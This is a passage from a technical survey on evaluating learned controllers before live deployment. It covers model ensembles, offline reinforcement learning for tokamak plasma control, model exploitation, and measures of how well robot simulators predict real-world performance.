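A prediction can be uncertain because the plant may respond differently to the same action on different occasions (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the log may contain too little about the situation (epistemic uncertainty). More data would reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* that limited data cannot single out one dynamics model.

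The network's σ covers only the noise. To measure the ignorance, engineers train a model ensemble, which consists of several networks that each learn from their own random resample of the log. Where the log is dense, the networks agree because they fit much the same data. Where it is empty, nothing holds them together and they usually diverge. For K networks, with μ̄ as the average of their means, the two parts are

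epistemic variance = (1/K) Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

aleatoric variance = (1/K) Σᵢ σᵢ²

and their sum is the total variance of the prediction.

Suppose five networks predict a drone's speed one step ahead. In gusty wind, at a height covered by the log, their means are 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 metres per second, each with a σ of 0.5. The epistemic variance is 0.004 and the aleatoric variance is 0.25, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the wind. In calm air, but at a tilt absent from the log, the means are 0.5, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.5, each with a σ of 0.1. The epistemic variance is then 1.0 and the aleatoric variance is 0.01. The average prediction is 2.0 in both cases, but it is unreliable in the second because the networks disagree so widely.

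Ensembles tend to underestimate the uncertainty in their predictions. Char and colleagues checked how often the true value fell inside their ensemble's prediction intervals at each confidence level. The actual percentage differed from the stated confidence level by about 30 percentage points on average, mostly because the intervals were too narrow.

### A controller for plasma rotation

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, in a ring-shaped chamber. The plasma rotates around the ring, usually faster at the core than at the edge, and this variation in speed, called the rotation profile, affects its stability. Operators have traditionally controlled only the average rotation. Sonker and colleagues tried to control the whole profile at the DIII-D tokamak, using only past data because they doubted that physics simulators were accurate enough.

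The researchers fitted 25 models of the plasma to data from about 18,000 past runs of the machine, known as shots. Each shot supplied roughly four seconds of data at 20-millisecond steps, all from the steady phase after start-up. The policy set four actuators: the power and torque of the neutral beams (which fire fast particles into the plasma), the gas flow, and the microwave heating. Its reward was the negative squared distance between the target profile and the actual one.

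For each training run, the team picked one of the 25 models at random and used it throughout, so that the policy had to cope with 25 versions of the machine. For testing, they drew a prediction from each of the 25 models at every step and used the average, because this came closest to the recorded shots. Averaging also made the test easier than the training, because it cuts the random noise in 25 independent draws to a fifth and hides any disagreement between the models. In the drone example, the average is 2.0 whether or not the networks agree.

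The team compared 13 methods on three past shots similar to the planned experiment, with ten random seeds for each. The table gives a selection.

| Method | How the policy learned | Tracking error in the models |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Trial and error in the 25 models | 29.50 |
| EDAC | From the log, with an ensemble of value estimates | 32.07 |
| MOBILE | In the models, with a penalty for uncertain predictions | 32.99 |
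| Imitation | By copying logged actions | 36.48 |
| RAMBO | In models altered to make the policy do badly | 40.05 |
| MOPO | In the models, with a penalty for uncertain predictions | 84.63 |
| ROMBRL | In models that adapt to the policy | 91.44 |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. It had the lowest error, and the team ran the PPO policy on the machine.

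In shot 203022 the controller took over at 1.5 seconds and quickly changed the beam torque to bring the rotation towards the first target. At 3 seconds the target dropped. The controller raised the gas flow sharply, lowered the torque slightly and raised the beam power a little, and the rotation fell. At 4.5 seconds the target moved close to the plasma's existing profile, and the controller stopped adjusting power and torque. Rotation near the core then jumped, for reasons the team could not find, and returned at about 5.2 seconds without the controller's intervention. Throughout the shot the rotation responded to changes in the target but stayed at a steady offset from it.

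One shot with responses in the right direction is encouraging but weak evidence. Sonker and colleagues say the added gas alone could not explain how much the plasma slowed, and they suspect that a nonlinear effect then locked the rotation in place. When they ran the same kind of target changes in their models, the actuators moved in similar directions but by very different amounts, and the tracking was noticeably better than in the shot.

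The team attributed most of the difference to the measurements. They had fitted the models to smooth profiles that physicists compute after a shot, while the live controller received noisier real-time estimates. They had also tried fitting models to the real-time signals, but the signals were too noisy. The models also had no actuator delays, so each action took effect at once. The data spanned more than a decade of upgrades, and old commands no longer reproduce old shots. The microwave sources and the beams also had problems on the day of the trial.

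The policy may have caused part of the offset. The published profiles from the shot are the same real-time estimates that the controller received, so the offset was present in its inputs, but the controller did not correct it. Those inputs included the present error but not the error accumulated over time. Control engineers usually add the accumulated error because a controller that reacts only to the present error can settle with a constant error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* reports a consistent offset for closely related policies even when they run inside the models. If the same thing happened at DIII-D, more accurate models would not have removed the offset.

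Learned controllers on this machine can avoid a steady offset. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that controllers for the magnetic fields reached their targets from the first shot without further tuning. But those fields determine the plasma's shape, which is better understood than its rotation.

### How a policy exploits its test model

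PPO trained in the same 25 models that the team later used to score it. The team also used the test to choose how much noise to add to the policy's inputs during training, raising it until the test results began to get worse. EDAC and imitation learned from the log alone, so they did not have this advantage. PPO beat EDAC by only 8%.

Access to the test models cannot be the whole explanation, because MOPO and ROMBRL had it too and did far worse. Sonker and colleagues conclude that penalties for uncertainty made policies too cautious. Such penalties are meant to protect against differences between the models and the real machine. When a policy is trained and tested in the same models, the penalties have little to protect against and mainly lower its performance. The table therefore cannot show whether they would have helped on the real tokamak.

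An optimiser that searches a model for high returns will also find the places where the model overestimates them. Researchers call this model exploitation. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) demonstrates it with a single actuator that can be set anywhere from −1 to 1, using a log that covers only settings between −0.3 and 0.3. A policy trained in an ordinary fitted model chose a setting outside the logged range, where the model's predictions were too favourable.

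In a similar case, suppose the true benefit of a setting u is u − u², and the log covers the settings from −0.3 to 0.3 evenly. The best straight line through these data is u − 0.03, which is never wrong by more than 0.06 within the logged range. The line predicts a benefit of 0.27 at u = 0.3 and 0.97 at full power (u = 1), but the true benefits are 0.21 and 0.

An ensemble would not reveal the mistake. If 25 such lines are each fitted to a resample of 1,000 logged points, their predictions at full power have a standard deviation of about 0.006, although all of them are wrong by almost 1. The predictions are close together because every fit is based on the assumption that the benefit is linear. Neural networks are more flexible, and their predictions usually differ more outside the data, but networks with the same design trained on the same log can also make the same mistake.

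*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by such reversals. With J for a policy's return in the plant and Ĵ for its return in the model, the model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The paper proves that reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, for example when it includes every small variation on some policy. The only exceptions are models that rank all the policies exactly as the plant does or rate them all the same. A short list of candidate policies may avoid reversals, but the paper finds no general condition that guarantees this.

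The theorem does not establish how large the reversed differences are, which makes the result less damning. For an evaluator who ignores small differences, the paper derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead the policy may plan in the model before larger reversals become possible.

### A benchmark built on a fitted model

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* introduces RL4F, a benchmark that uses a fitted model in place of the machine throughout. Its reference ensemble consists of 25 models of DIII-D, fitted to about 18,000 shots. To create artificial shots, the developers start from real plasma states, replay the recorded actuator settings, and use the ensemble to predict what happens next. Filtering leaves 5,882 of these shots. The developers train the competing methods on most of them, then use the same ensemble to score the resulting policies on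 300 test shots, with ten seeds for each.

The four tasks are to track profiles of rotation, density, temperature and pressure. Methods that learn a model did best on each task, but no single method was best on all four. RAMBO had the lowest errors on rotation but the highest on temperature.

For rotation, the ranking is almost unrelated to the earlier one, with a rank correlation of about −0.1 across the 12 methods that both studies tested. RAMBO had the lowest error (8.03), followed by COMBO (8.09), MOPO (8.66) and PPO (9.36), and MOBILE had the highest (26.86). Among the shared methods, MOPO rose from last place to third and MOBILE fell from third to last.

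The two rankings may differ because the benchmark used 300 test shots instead of three. Its competitors also had to fit their own models to the generated data, whereas in the earlier study they could train in the scoring ensemble itself. That makes the benchmark a fairer comparison. But nobody knows which ranking is more accurate for DIII-D, because the rotation experiment tested only the PPO policy on the machine.

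The paper takes its small standard errors as a sign that the gaps between methods are systematic, which is reasonable for the artificial plant. But the standard errors measure variation between test shots and seeds, and every test uses the same ensemble, so they leave out any error in the ensemble itself. RL4F shows how well a method can learn to control an unknown plant from logs, but it is much weaker evidence of how the resulting controller would behave in a tokamak. *NeoRL-2* (2025), a benchmark covering fusion and other industries, acknowledges this limit. Its developers built simulators because real-world evaluation was infeasible, and they say the simulators need not be very realistic.

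### Separate models and later shots

The simplest protection against exploitation is to score a policy in models that it was not trained in. Char and colleagues did this in an earlier project at DIII-D, which they believed to be the first to learn feedback control of a tokamak from logged data alone. They fitted models to 15,534 shots, using time steps of 100 milliseconds. They trained the policies in one set of models and scored them in a second set, whose training data also included shots not used for the first. They took the starting states for the tests from past shots reserved for that purpose. In these tests, policies trained with SAC, another standard algorithm, generalised worse than those trained with PPO.

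The two sets of models were only partly separate. They had the same design and shared most of their data, so both could contain the same mistake. The team also trained the final policies in the second set, which left only the reserved shots as an independent check. An evaluator can make the test models more independent by fitting them to entirely different shots and giving them a different design.

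The choice of test shots also matters, because a new controller will run on the machine as it is now, and the latest shots in the log are the closest record of that. Char and colleagues held out the newest 10% of shots. On these, their models explained 46% of the variance in one measure of plasma pressure and 33% on average across all outputs. They think the scores are low partly because the newer shots differ meaningfully from the older ones. RL4F instead picks its test shots at random, which mixes old and new shots and so hides any drift in the machine.

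The live session produced one success and two failures. In the first test, the team used the models only to choose constant beam settings in advance. The pressure measure hit its target, and the plasma stayed within the range that the models had predicted. In the second test, a learned controller followed rising pressure targets but overshot the last one and oscillated. A disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, ended the test. The team later found a fault in the set-up that made the beam power change by more than the controller had requested. In the third test, a controller for the difference in rotation between two places in the plasma failed to track its targets.

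Afterwards the team replayed these shots in the models. The replays reproduced the poor rotation tracking, so simulating the shots beforehand might have revealed this problem. They did not reproduce the overshoot or the oscillation, probably because the models did not include the beam fault.

The models' predictions occasionally diverged to absurd values, so the team confined each variable, and the amount it could change in one step, to the middle 95% of the logged range. These limits are sensible for training, but they also stop a policy from driving the model far out of range, even if that policy would make the real plasma unstable. An evaluator should therefore check how often a run reaches the limits before concluding that a controller is stable.

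### Testing with the signals and actuators of the live run

Testing with the real-time estimates could have revealed part of the gap at DIII-D before the shot. The models can still use the smooth profiles as long as the policy receives inputs closer to those it will get on the machine. For past shots with both kinds of profile, the evaluator can record the difference between them and add it to the policy's inputs during the test. The differences are best added in sequences as recorded. The noise that Sonker and colleagues added during training averaged zero, so it could not imitate an estimate that stays too high for half a second.

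The test should also account for actuator delay and error. The evaluator can estimate both by comparing requested with achieved beam power in past shots, then apply them to the policy's commands before the model receives those commands. Some runs should simulate a microwave source failing or a beam delivering only part of its power.

If any live runs exist, even of an earlier controller, the evaluator can compare the model's predicted return with the return measured on the plant. *Dream-MPC* (2026) made this comparison for a simulated two-link pendulum, with ten runs for each of three seeds. The differences were small, which the paper attributes to a short prediction horizon and to replanning at every step. Predicted and measured returns may differ more for a controller trained on long runs in the model.

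### Assuming the worst that the data allow

A test can also be deliberately pessimistic. Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation*, propose a method called HAMBO, which looks for the lowest return that is still compatible with the data. It starts from an ensemble's mean prediction μ̄ and epistemic standard deviation σₑ, and adds an imaginary opponent that chooses the plant's response at every step:

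x̂ₖ₊₁ = μ̄(x̂ₖ,uₖ) + β·η(x̂ₖ,uₖ)·σₑ(x̂ₖ,uₖ) + noise

The factor β sets the width of the interval that should contain the plant's true average response. The opponent picks η between −1 and 1 for each state variable. Finding the most harmful choice is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the opponent minimises the policy's return. If, with probability 1 − δ, the intervals contain the true average response at every state and action, the lowest possible return is a valid lower bound with at least that probability. In practice the search may miss the worst case, which makes the result too optimistic.

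The opponent can push in the same direction at every step, so the bound loosens as runs get longer, and it loosens fastest in plants that amplify existing errors. The method is therefore most useful for short runs and for plants that damp errors.

In a simpler version, the opponent chooses one model and keeps it for the whole run. The evaluator runs the policy in each model separately and takes the lowest average return. With more than about twenty models, Rothfuss and colleagues recommend a low quantile instead of the minimum. For the 25 DIII-D models, this could be the second- or third-worst result. Reporting it beside the ensemble average would need no new data and would show how much the result depends on which model is right.

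Neural networks rarely satisfy the condition on the intervals, so Rothfuss and colleagues rescale the intervals using a withheld part of the log. This does not restore the formal guarantee, although they report that the bounds were reliable and tight in simulated control tasks. The withheld part has the same gaps as the rest of the log. In the example with the straight lines, it contains no setting above 0.3, so rescaling cannot reveal the error at full power. The pessimistic estimate would still be close to 0.97, although the true value is zero. Measuring how far the policy's proposed actions are from the logged ones would reveal the problem.

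## Testing in a simulator, and measuring whether the simulator predicts reality

A model fitted only to logs must extrapolate to conditions the logs don't cover. A simulator built from physics gives a better basis for predicting those conditions, because gravity and friction work the same way at a tilt that no log contains. It can still be wrong if its parameters are inaccurate or its builders left something out. Engineers call the resulting difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on the plant the sim-to-real gap.

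Before relying on simulated results for a new policy, an evaluator can measure how well the simulator predicts reality. The evaluator first calibrates the simulator and varies the parameters that calibration leaves uncertain. The evaluator then runs several known policies in the simulator and on the real system, from matching starting conditions, and scores how closely the results agree. If they agree closely, there is some reason to trust the simulator's results for a new policy.

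### Calibration and parameter variation

A simulator has parameters θ, such as masses, friction coefficients and motor delays. Calibration looks for the values that best reproduce recorded motion:

θ* = the θ that minimises Σₖ ‖xₖ − x̂ₖ(θ)‖²

Here xₖ is the recorded state and x̂ₖ(θ) is the state simulated from the same starting state and actions. As a simple example, a block leaves a pusher at 1 metre per second and slides 17 cm before it stops. The sliding distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the block's speed as it leaves the pusher and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so the friction coefficient μ is about 0.30.

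Soft objects have far more parameters. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) represent a plush toy or a rope as many small masses joined by springs. They film a person moving the object by hand, then adjust the stiffness of each spring until the simulated object moves like the filmed one.

Their policies act on camera images, so the simulator must also look realistic. The team scans the workspace with a phone and uses Gaussian splatting to represent it as a three-dimensional model made of many small coloured blobs, which a computer can render from any viewpoint. Phones and robot cameras record colours differently, so the team also fits a quadratic formula that converts one camera's colours into the other's.

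Recorded motion may not be enough to determine every parameter. Suppose a log shows a cart accelerating at 5 metres per second squared. A 2 kg cart with a 10-newton motor fits the log, and so does a 4 kg cart with a 20-newton motor. No log of the unloaded cart, however long, would show which is right, but with an extra load of 2 kg, the first would accelerate at 2.5 metres per second squared and the second at 3.3.

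It is safer to run the policy under many parameter values that fit the data and to report the worst result beside the average. If the friction coefficient could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, the sliding block could stop after anywhere from 13 to 25 cm. A controller that succeeds only when the block stops near 17 cm is not ready to be tested on the real table.

Developers use the same idea in training, where it is called domain randomisation. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this with *SimFoundry*, a system that turns a video of a scene into a simulation. They randomised surface materials and camera positions, and for one robot also the height of the table. A policy trained this way also needs tests at values outside its training range, since tests inside the range mostly repeat its training conditions.

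### Running policies in both worlds

Comparing the simulator with the real plant requires several policies that can safely run on the plant. These may be older controllers or checkpoints, which are copies of one policy saved at different stages of training. Each policy should face the same tasks, starting positions, time limit and definition of success in the simulator and on the plant.

Zhang and colleagues used between 16 and 27 fixed starting arrangements per task. To set up a real run, an operator moved the objects until the live camera picture matched the simulated scene laid over it. Ranawaka and colleagues divided each object's starting area into a five-by-five grid and ran each policy 25 times. They used the same areas in simulation and in reality but deliberately did not always match the exact positions, to compare performance over the whole range of starting positions.

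Matching the starting positions exactly allows a stricter check than comparing overall success rates, because each simulated run can be compared with its real counterpart. Suppose a policy succeeds from ten of twenty starting positions in reality, and only from the other ten in simulation. Both success rates are 50%, yet the simulator is wrong about every run. *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot arms, reports a milder case in which one policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones, but did so differently in simulation than in reality.

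Training conditions in simulation may also need to match the real ones. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared robot vision systems in simulation and on hardware. The researchers gave the simulated policies as many demonstrations as the real ones had, and scored the last checkpoint instead of the best, because finding the best would take too many trials on a real robot. These changes made the simulated results better predictors of the real ones.

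### Measuring agreement

Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and Sᵢ its simulated rate, with averages R̄ and S̄ over N policies. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

r = Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[ Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² ]

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's rank correlation, also used in ranking policies by logged data, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their rates.

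Neither takes account of what a wrong ranking costs. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) does. For each pair of policies, it asks whether simulation and reality agree on whether i does worse than j. If they disagree, the violation V(i,j) is the real difference |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, and otherwise it is zero. The score averages each policy's largest violation:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i,j)

Zero is the best possible score. Three policies are enough to show how the measures differ:

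| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Although the Pearson correlation is high, at about 0.80, the simulator ranks B first, and B's real success rate is 20 percentage points lower than A's. Spearman's correlation is only 0.5. Because the simulator puts A and B in the wrong order and their real rates differ by 0.2, MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.133.

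### What a good score can hide

All three measures can be perfect even when every simulated success rate is wrong. If a simulator halves the real success rates of A, B and C to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.15, both correlations are 1 and MMRV is 0. But A fails 60% of the time in the simulator, compared with 20% in reality.

A simulator can rank policies correctly but get their success rates wrong. In one of the tasks in *SimFoundry*, a robot opens a drawer, puts a marker inside and closes it. Three policies succeeded in 48%, 60% and 32% of real runs, but in only 4%, 20% and 0% of simulated ones. The Pearson correlation was still 0.915, and MMRV was zero. The simulator underestimated success here, but one that overestimated it by as much could get the same scores. An evaluator who has to show that failures are rarer than some limit needs accurate rates, and correcting the simulated ones takes real runs.

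A high correlation over a few policies can also be luck. If simulated and real scores are unrelated and normally distributed, the Pearson correlation exceeds 0.9 about 14% of the time with three policies and about 2% with five. A simulator that ranks at random has a one-in-six chance of putting three policies in the right order.

A very bad policy can also inflate a correlation, as the failed bus controllers may have done. For example, if four policies have real success rates of 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74, and a simulator scores them in reverse order, at 0.74, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.80, the Pearson correlation is −1. Adding a fifth policy that always fails both in the simulator and in reality raises the correlation to 0.99, although the simulator still gets every choice among the usable policies wrong. With all five policies, Spearman's correlation is 0 and MMRV is 0.04, which is low because the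 misordered policies have nearly equal real success rates.

Mixing tasks of different difficulty has a similar effect. *WorldComposer* (2026), another scene-building system, reports a correlation of 0.91 over three tasks, four types of policy and several levels of difficulty. Much of that correlation may come from the gap between easy and hard levels, but *WorldComposer* also reports that its simulations preserved the policy rankings, which is more useful. In *X2Real*, the correlation was 0.96 on general manipulation tasks and 0.74 on all tasks. Both figures come from a single policy, so they measure how well the simulator identifies hard tasks, not whether it would pick the better of two policies.

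Success rates measured in real trials are also uncertain. If a policy succeeds in 12 of 16 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 48% to 93%. When two policies perform almost equally well, which one scores higher in real trials is partly chance, so even a perfect simulator would sometimes rank them differently.

### Early comparisons

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, call the Pearson correlation between simulated and real performance the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient. They scanned a laboratory to build a virtual copy, then ran nine navigation policies in both. With the simulator settings of a public competition, the correlation for success was only 0.18. The policies had learned to exploit flawed collision physics by sliding along walls, which took them through gaps a real robot could not pass. After the team changed the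 settings, the correlation rose to 0.844.

They also proposed tuning the simulator to raise the correlation. This requires no new real runs, because changing the test settings alters only the simulated scores. But with only nine policies, trying enough settings will produce some simulated scores that agree with the real ones by chance. A fair check keeps a few policies out of the tuning and measures the agreement on those.

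SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tasks from 2024, applied the approach to arms that handle objects. Its developers tested policies trained only on real data and tried to reduce the mismatch between simulation and reality in both the camera images and the arm's response to commands. To make the images more realistic, they placed simulated objects in front of photographs of the real scene, as in green-screen filming. They also introduced mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a measure of how badly a simulator misranks policies compared with their real-world performance. The green-screen method suits fixed cameras, but a camera on the robot's wrist views the background from a new angle at every step, which is one reason later projects scan the whole scene.

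Most policies in the later studies learn by copying human demonstrations rather than through reinforcement learning. Many are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. The agreement measures need only success rates, so they work for either kind of policy. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning inside the simulator has had more opportunity to exploit the simulator's flaws, as the wall-sliding shows. Agreement measured on policies that copy demonstrations is therefore weaker evidence that the simulator will predict how a policy trained this way performs in reality.

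### Simulators rebuilt from real scenes

Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of policy, at several checkpoints each, on packing a plush toy, threading a rope through a clip and pushing a T-shaped block to a target. They then removed parts of their calibration to see how much each contributed. The baseline was IsaacLab, a general-purpose robot simulator, which could not simulate the plush toy stably. The table gives the Pearson correlations with real success.

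| Simulator | Toy packing | Rope routing | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calibration | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| No colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Less accurate physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab | – | 0.237 | 0.649 |

The most important calibration depended on the task. In block pushing, where the policy judges the block's position from images, wrong colours reduced the simulator's accuracy most. In packing, the most harmful error was using one stiffness for the entire plush toy, because its limbs then no longer fitted into the box. A simulator that is good enough for one task may therefore fail on another, even at the same table.

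Simulated performance also rose and fell with real performance during training. One toy-packing policy peaked at 5,000 training steps and was much worse by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. This makes the simulator useful for choosing which checkpoints to try on the robot, even where the simulated and real rates differ.

On rope routing, IsaacLab had a better MMRV (0.270) than the version without colour correction (0.343), despite a far lower correlation. This happened because almost every policy did badly in IsaacLab, which left fewer clear misorderings to count. When two policies tie in simulation, the formula counts the error against only one of them. A low MMRV is therefore poor evidence that a simulator predicts reality if nearly every policy fails in it.

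*SimFoundry* automates much of this work. From one video, it identifies the objects, generates their shapes, estimates properties such as mass and friction, and assembles a simulated scene. Ranawaka and colleagues compared three to five policies on each of seven tasks, with 25 runs per policy and task. The average Pearson correlation was 0.911 and the average MMRV was 0.018, but for three of the tasks the correlation was calculated from only three policies.

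The drawer task shows how an evaluator can locate a fault in a simulator. When the team started the simulated runs with the drawer already open, the first policy's success rate rose from 4% to 52%, and the second's from 20% to 76%. If the later steps are equally hard whether or not the drawer starts open, the policies opened the simulated drawer only about 8% and 26% of the time. In the real world, they completed the whole task 48% and 60% of the time, so they must have opened the drawer at least that often. The simulated drawer was evidently much harder to open than the real one.

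Ranawaka and colleagues also compared *SimFoundry* with *PolaRiS* (2025), which builds simulated scenes from video scans. The average correlation was more than 0.59 lower for *PolaRiS*. In one task, every policy scored zero in *PolaRiS*, so the correlation was undefined. However, *PolaRiS* recommends training each policy briefly on simulated data before testing it, and Ranawaka and colleagues skipped this step because they wanted to test unmodified policies. They also built the *PolaRiS* scenes themselves. The comparison supports *SimFoundry* for policies that have not been adapted to the simulator, but it does not show how *PolaRiS* performs when used as intended.

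Testing a policy in the simulator that produced its training data is riskier. Ranawaka and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to throw away rubbish using only simulated demonstrations. The policy succeeded in 97% of simulated runs and none of the real ones. When they added one, three and nine variants of the objects to the training data, real success was 9%, 45% and 28% respectively, while simulated success in the original scene stayed at 97% or 98%. An evaluator with only those simulated scores could not have distinguished the policy that failed every real run from the one that succeeded in 45% of them.

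### Video models as simulators

Some recent simulators predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's intended movements, without using equations of motion. The policy then acts on the predicted images. Like the tokamak teams' models, these simulators are fitted to data, but they start from models trained on large collections of general video, so they contain some information about objects that never appear in the robot's logs.

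In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to robot data. The adapted model generates all four of the robot's camera views together to keep them consistent. The team compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real runs of eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks with a two-armed robot. In familiar conditions, they used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged from each generated video whether the policy had succeeded. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than the real ones.

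The team then tested unfamiliar conditions by using an image editor to change the background, add small or large toys as distractions, or replace the object that the robot had to handle. They built matching scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object would lower success the most and distractions the least. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, and MMRV was 0.06. With only four kinds of change, though, unrelated scores would reach a correlation of 0.86 about 7% of the time. Further tests with five policies also showed strong correlations, especially for changed backgrounds and distractions. All five did badly with new objects, so there was little difference between them to rank.

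The team searched for unsafe behaviour by editing images to create situations that would be dangerous to stage. But the video model sometimes generates false details. In one run, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. The model also simulated contact with small objects unreliably. Each run lasted only eight seconds, too short to show a slow drift.

Errors also compound in video models over longer runs, because the models usually train on real past images but then run on their own predictions. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reduces this mismatch by training the model on partly processed versions of its own output, mixed with real images so that it keeps learning the true effect of each action. Its simulated runs last 30 seconds.

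*RoboWorld* compares its simulator's results with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robot trials in many places. Eight policies started from the same camera images as in the real trials, and the simulator produced 4,186 runs. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, scored each run from 0 to 5. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. The comparison took the equivalent of 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

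This is strong evidence that the simulator can rank policies by their average over many scenes. The correlation grew with the number of runs, presumably because errors in individual scenes averaged out, so it is weaker evidence about any one scene. If a video error makes an object vanish, the policy still gets credit for its progress up to that point. This makes the ranking fairer, but it means a score cannot be read as a probability of success.

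*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) extends stable video prediction to more than ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. It reports a strong correlation between simulated and real performance across several tasks. A stable video can still be wrong, so long simulated runs need to be compared with real runs separately.

### Comparing simulators on the same tasks

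*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators using the same five policies, whereas developers usually validate their own simulator with tasks and policies they chose themselves. The comparison covers nine tabletop tasks under four kinds of change: lighting and image quality, object positions, instruction wording, and unfamiliar objects. The researchers made 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The table averages the results over the four kinds of change.

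| Simulator | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

SIMPLER has no test with unfamiliar objects, so its averages cover only three kinds of change. The paper also warns against reading the results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

The averages hide large differences between types of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real one when the instructions were reworded (a Spearman correlation of 1), but had no correlation with it under visual changes. An evaluator who had validated VLA-Arena only with reworded instructions would have missed this.

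The study also asks whether the policies fail for the same reasons in both worlds. For each policy, it measures the harm done by a kind of change d as

I(d) = (highest success − success under d) / (highest success − lowest success)

with the highest and lowest taken over all the kinds of change. The most harmful change scores 1 and the least harmful 0. On the real robot, the averages were 1.00 for unfamiliar objects, 0.68 for new positions, 0.24 for reworded instructions and 0.01 for visual changes. REALM produced the same order. In VLA-Arena, new positions did the most harm (1.00) and unfamiliar objects much less (0.30), so a developer relying on it would have worked on the wrong weakness.

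In REALM, brief extra training in the simulator improved agreement between simulated and real results, raising the average Spearman correlation from 0.700 to 0.875 and lowering MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the pattern of weaknesses matched reality less well than with no extra training, probably because the policies had begun to repeat fixed movements. An adapted copy is also no longer quite the policy that will run on the robot.

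Small differences in these scores are weak evidence because the team made only five real runs for each combination of policy, task and change. Over nine tasks that gives 45 runs per policy for each kind of change, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. By comparison, the drop in MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015 is 1.5 points.

### Magnetic control of a tokamak

Sometimes there are no earlier policies whose simulated and real performance can be compared, so the case for a live trial has to rest on the simulator's physics. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes controllers that were trained entirely in simulation and then run on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, with no further training. The controllers read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.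 They held the plasma in several shapes, and in one experiment kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

The simulator used well-established equations to compute how the coil currents moved and shaped the plasma. Other properties, such as the plasma's electrical resistance and pressure, were harder to predict, so the team varied them during training within ranges based on past experiments. They also added sensor noise, modelled the power supplies' delays, and used the reward to keep the policy away from conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. The network had to be small enough to compute each action within a tenth of a millisecond.

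The DIII-D controllers of 2025, which reached their target shapes from the first shot, also learned in a physics simulator. The simulator's developers compared its plasma shapes and magnetic signals with measurements from DIII-D. This comparison tests the simulator's physics directly and needs no earlier learned controller, but it does not show how the plasma will respond to a new controller's commands, which may differ from any in the records. The successes at both machines also depended on choosing a problem with a trusted simulator, since the team that controlled rotation at DIII-D had no equally trusted one.

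### Training policies that are easier to assess

All these methods take the policy as given and try to improve the test. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes changing the training, so that the policy becomes easier to predict from a few runs in a cheap assessment environment, which can differ from the place where the policy will work. In essence, the policy π maximises

J(π) − λ·(Ĵ(π) − J(π))²

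where J is its return in the deployment environment, Ĵ is the return predicted from the assessment runs, and λ sets the importance of accurate prediction. Ordinary training corresponds to λ = 0.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that earns 100 points, which the assessment mispredicts by 10, or a plain route that earns 95, which it mispredicts by 2. With λ = 0.1, the shortcut scores 100 − 0.1 × 10² = 90 and the plain route scores 95 − 0.1 × 2² = 94.6, so training favours the more predictable plain route even though it earns five points less.

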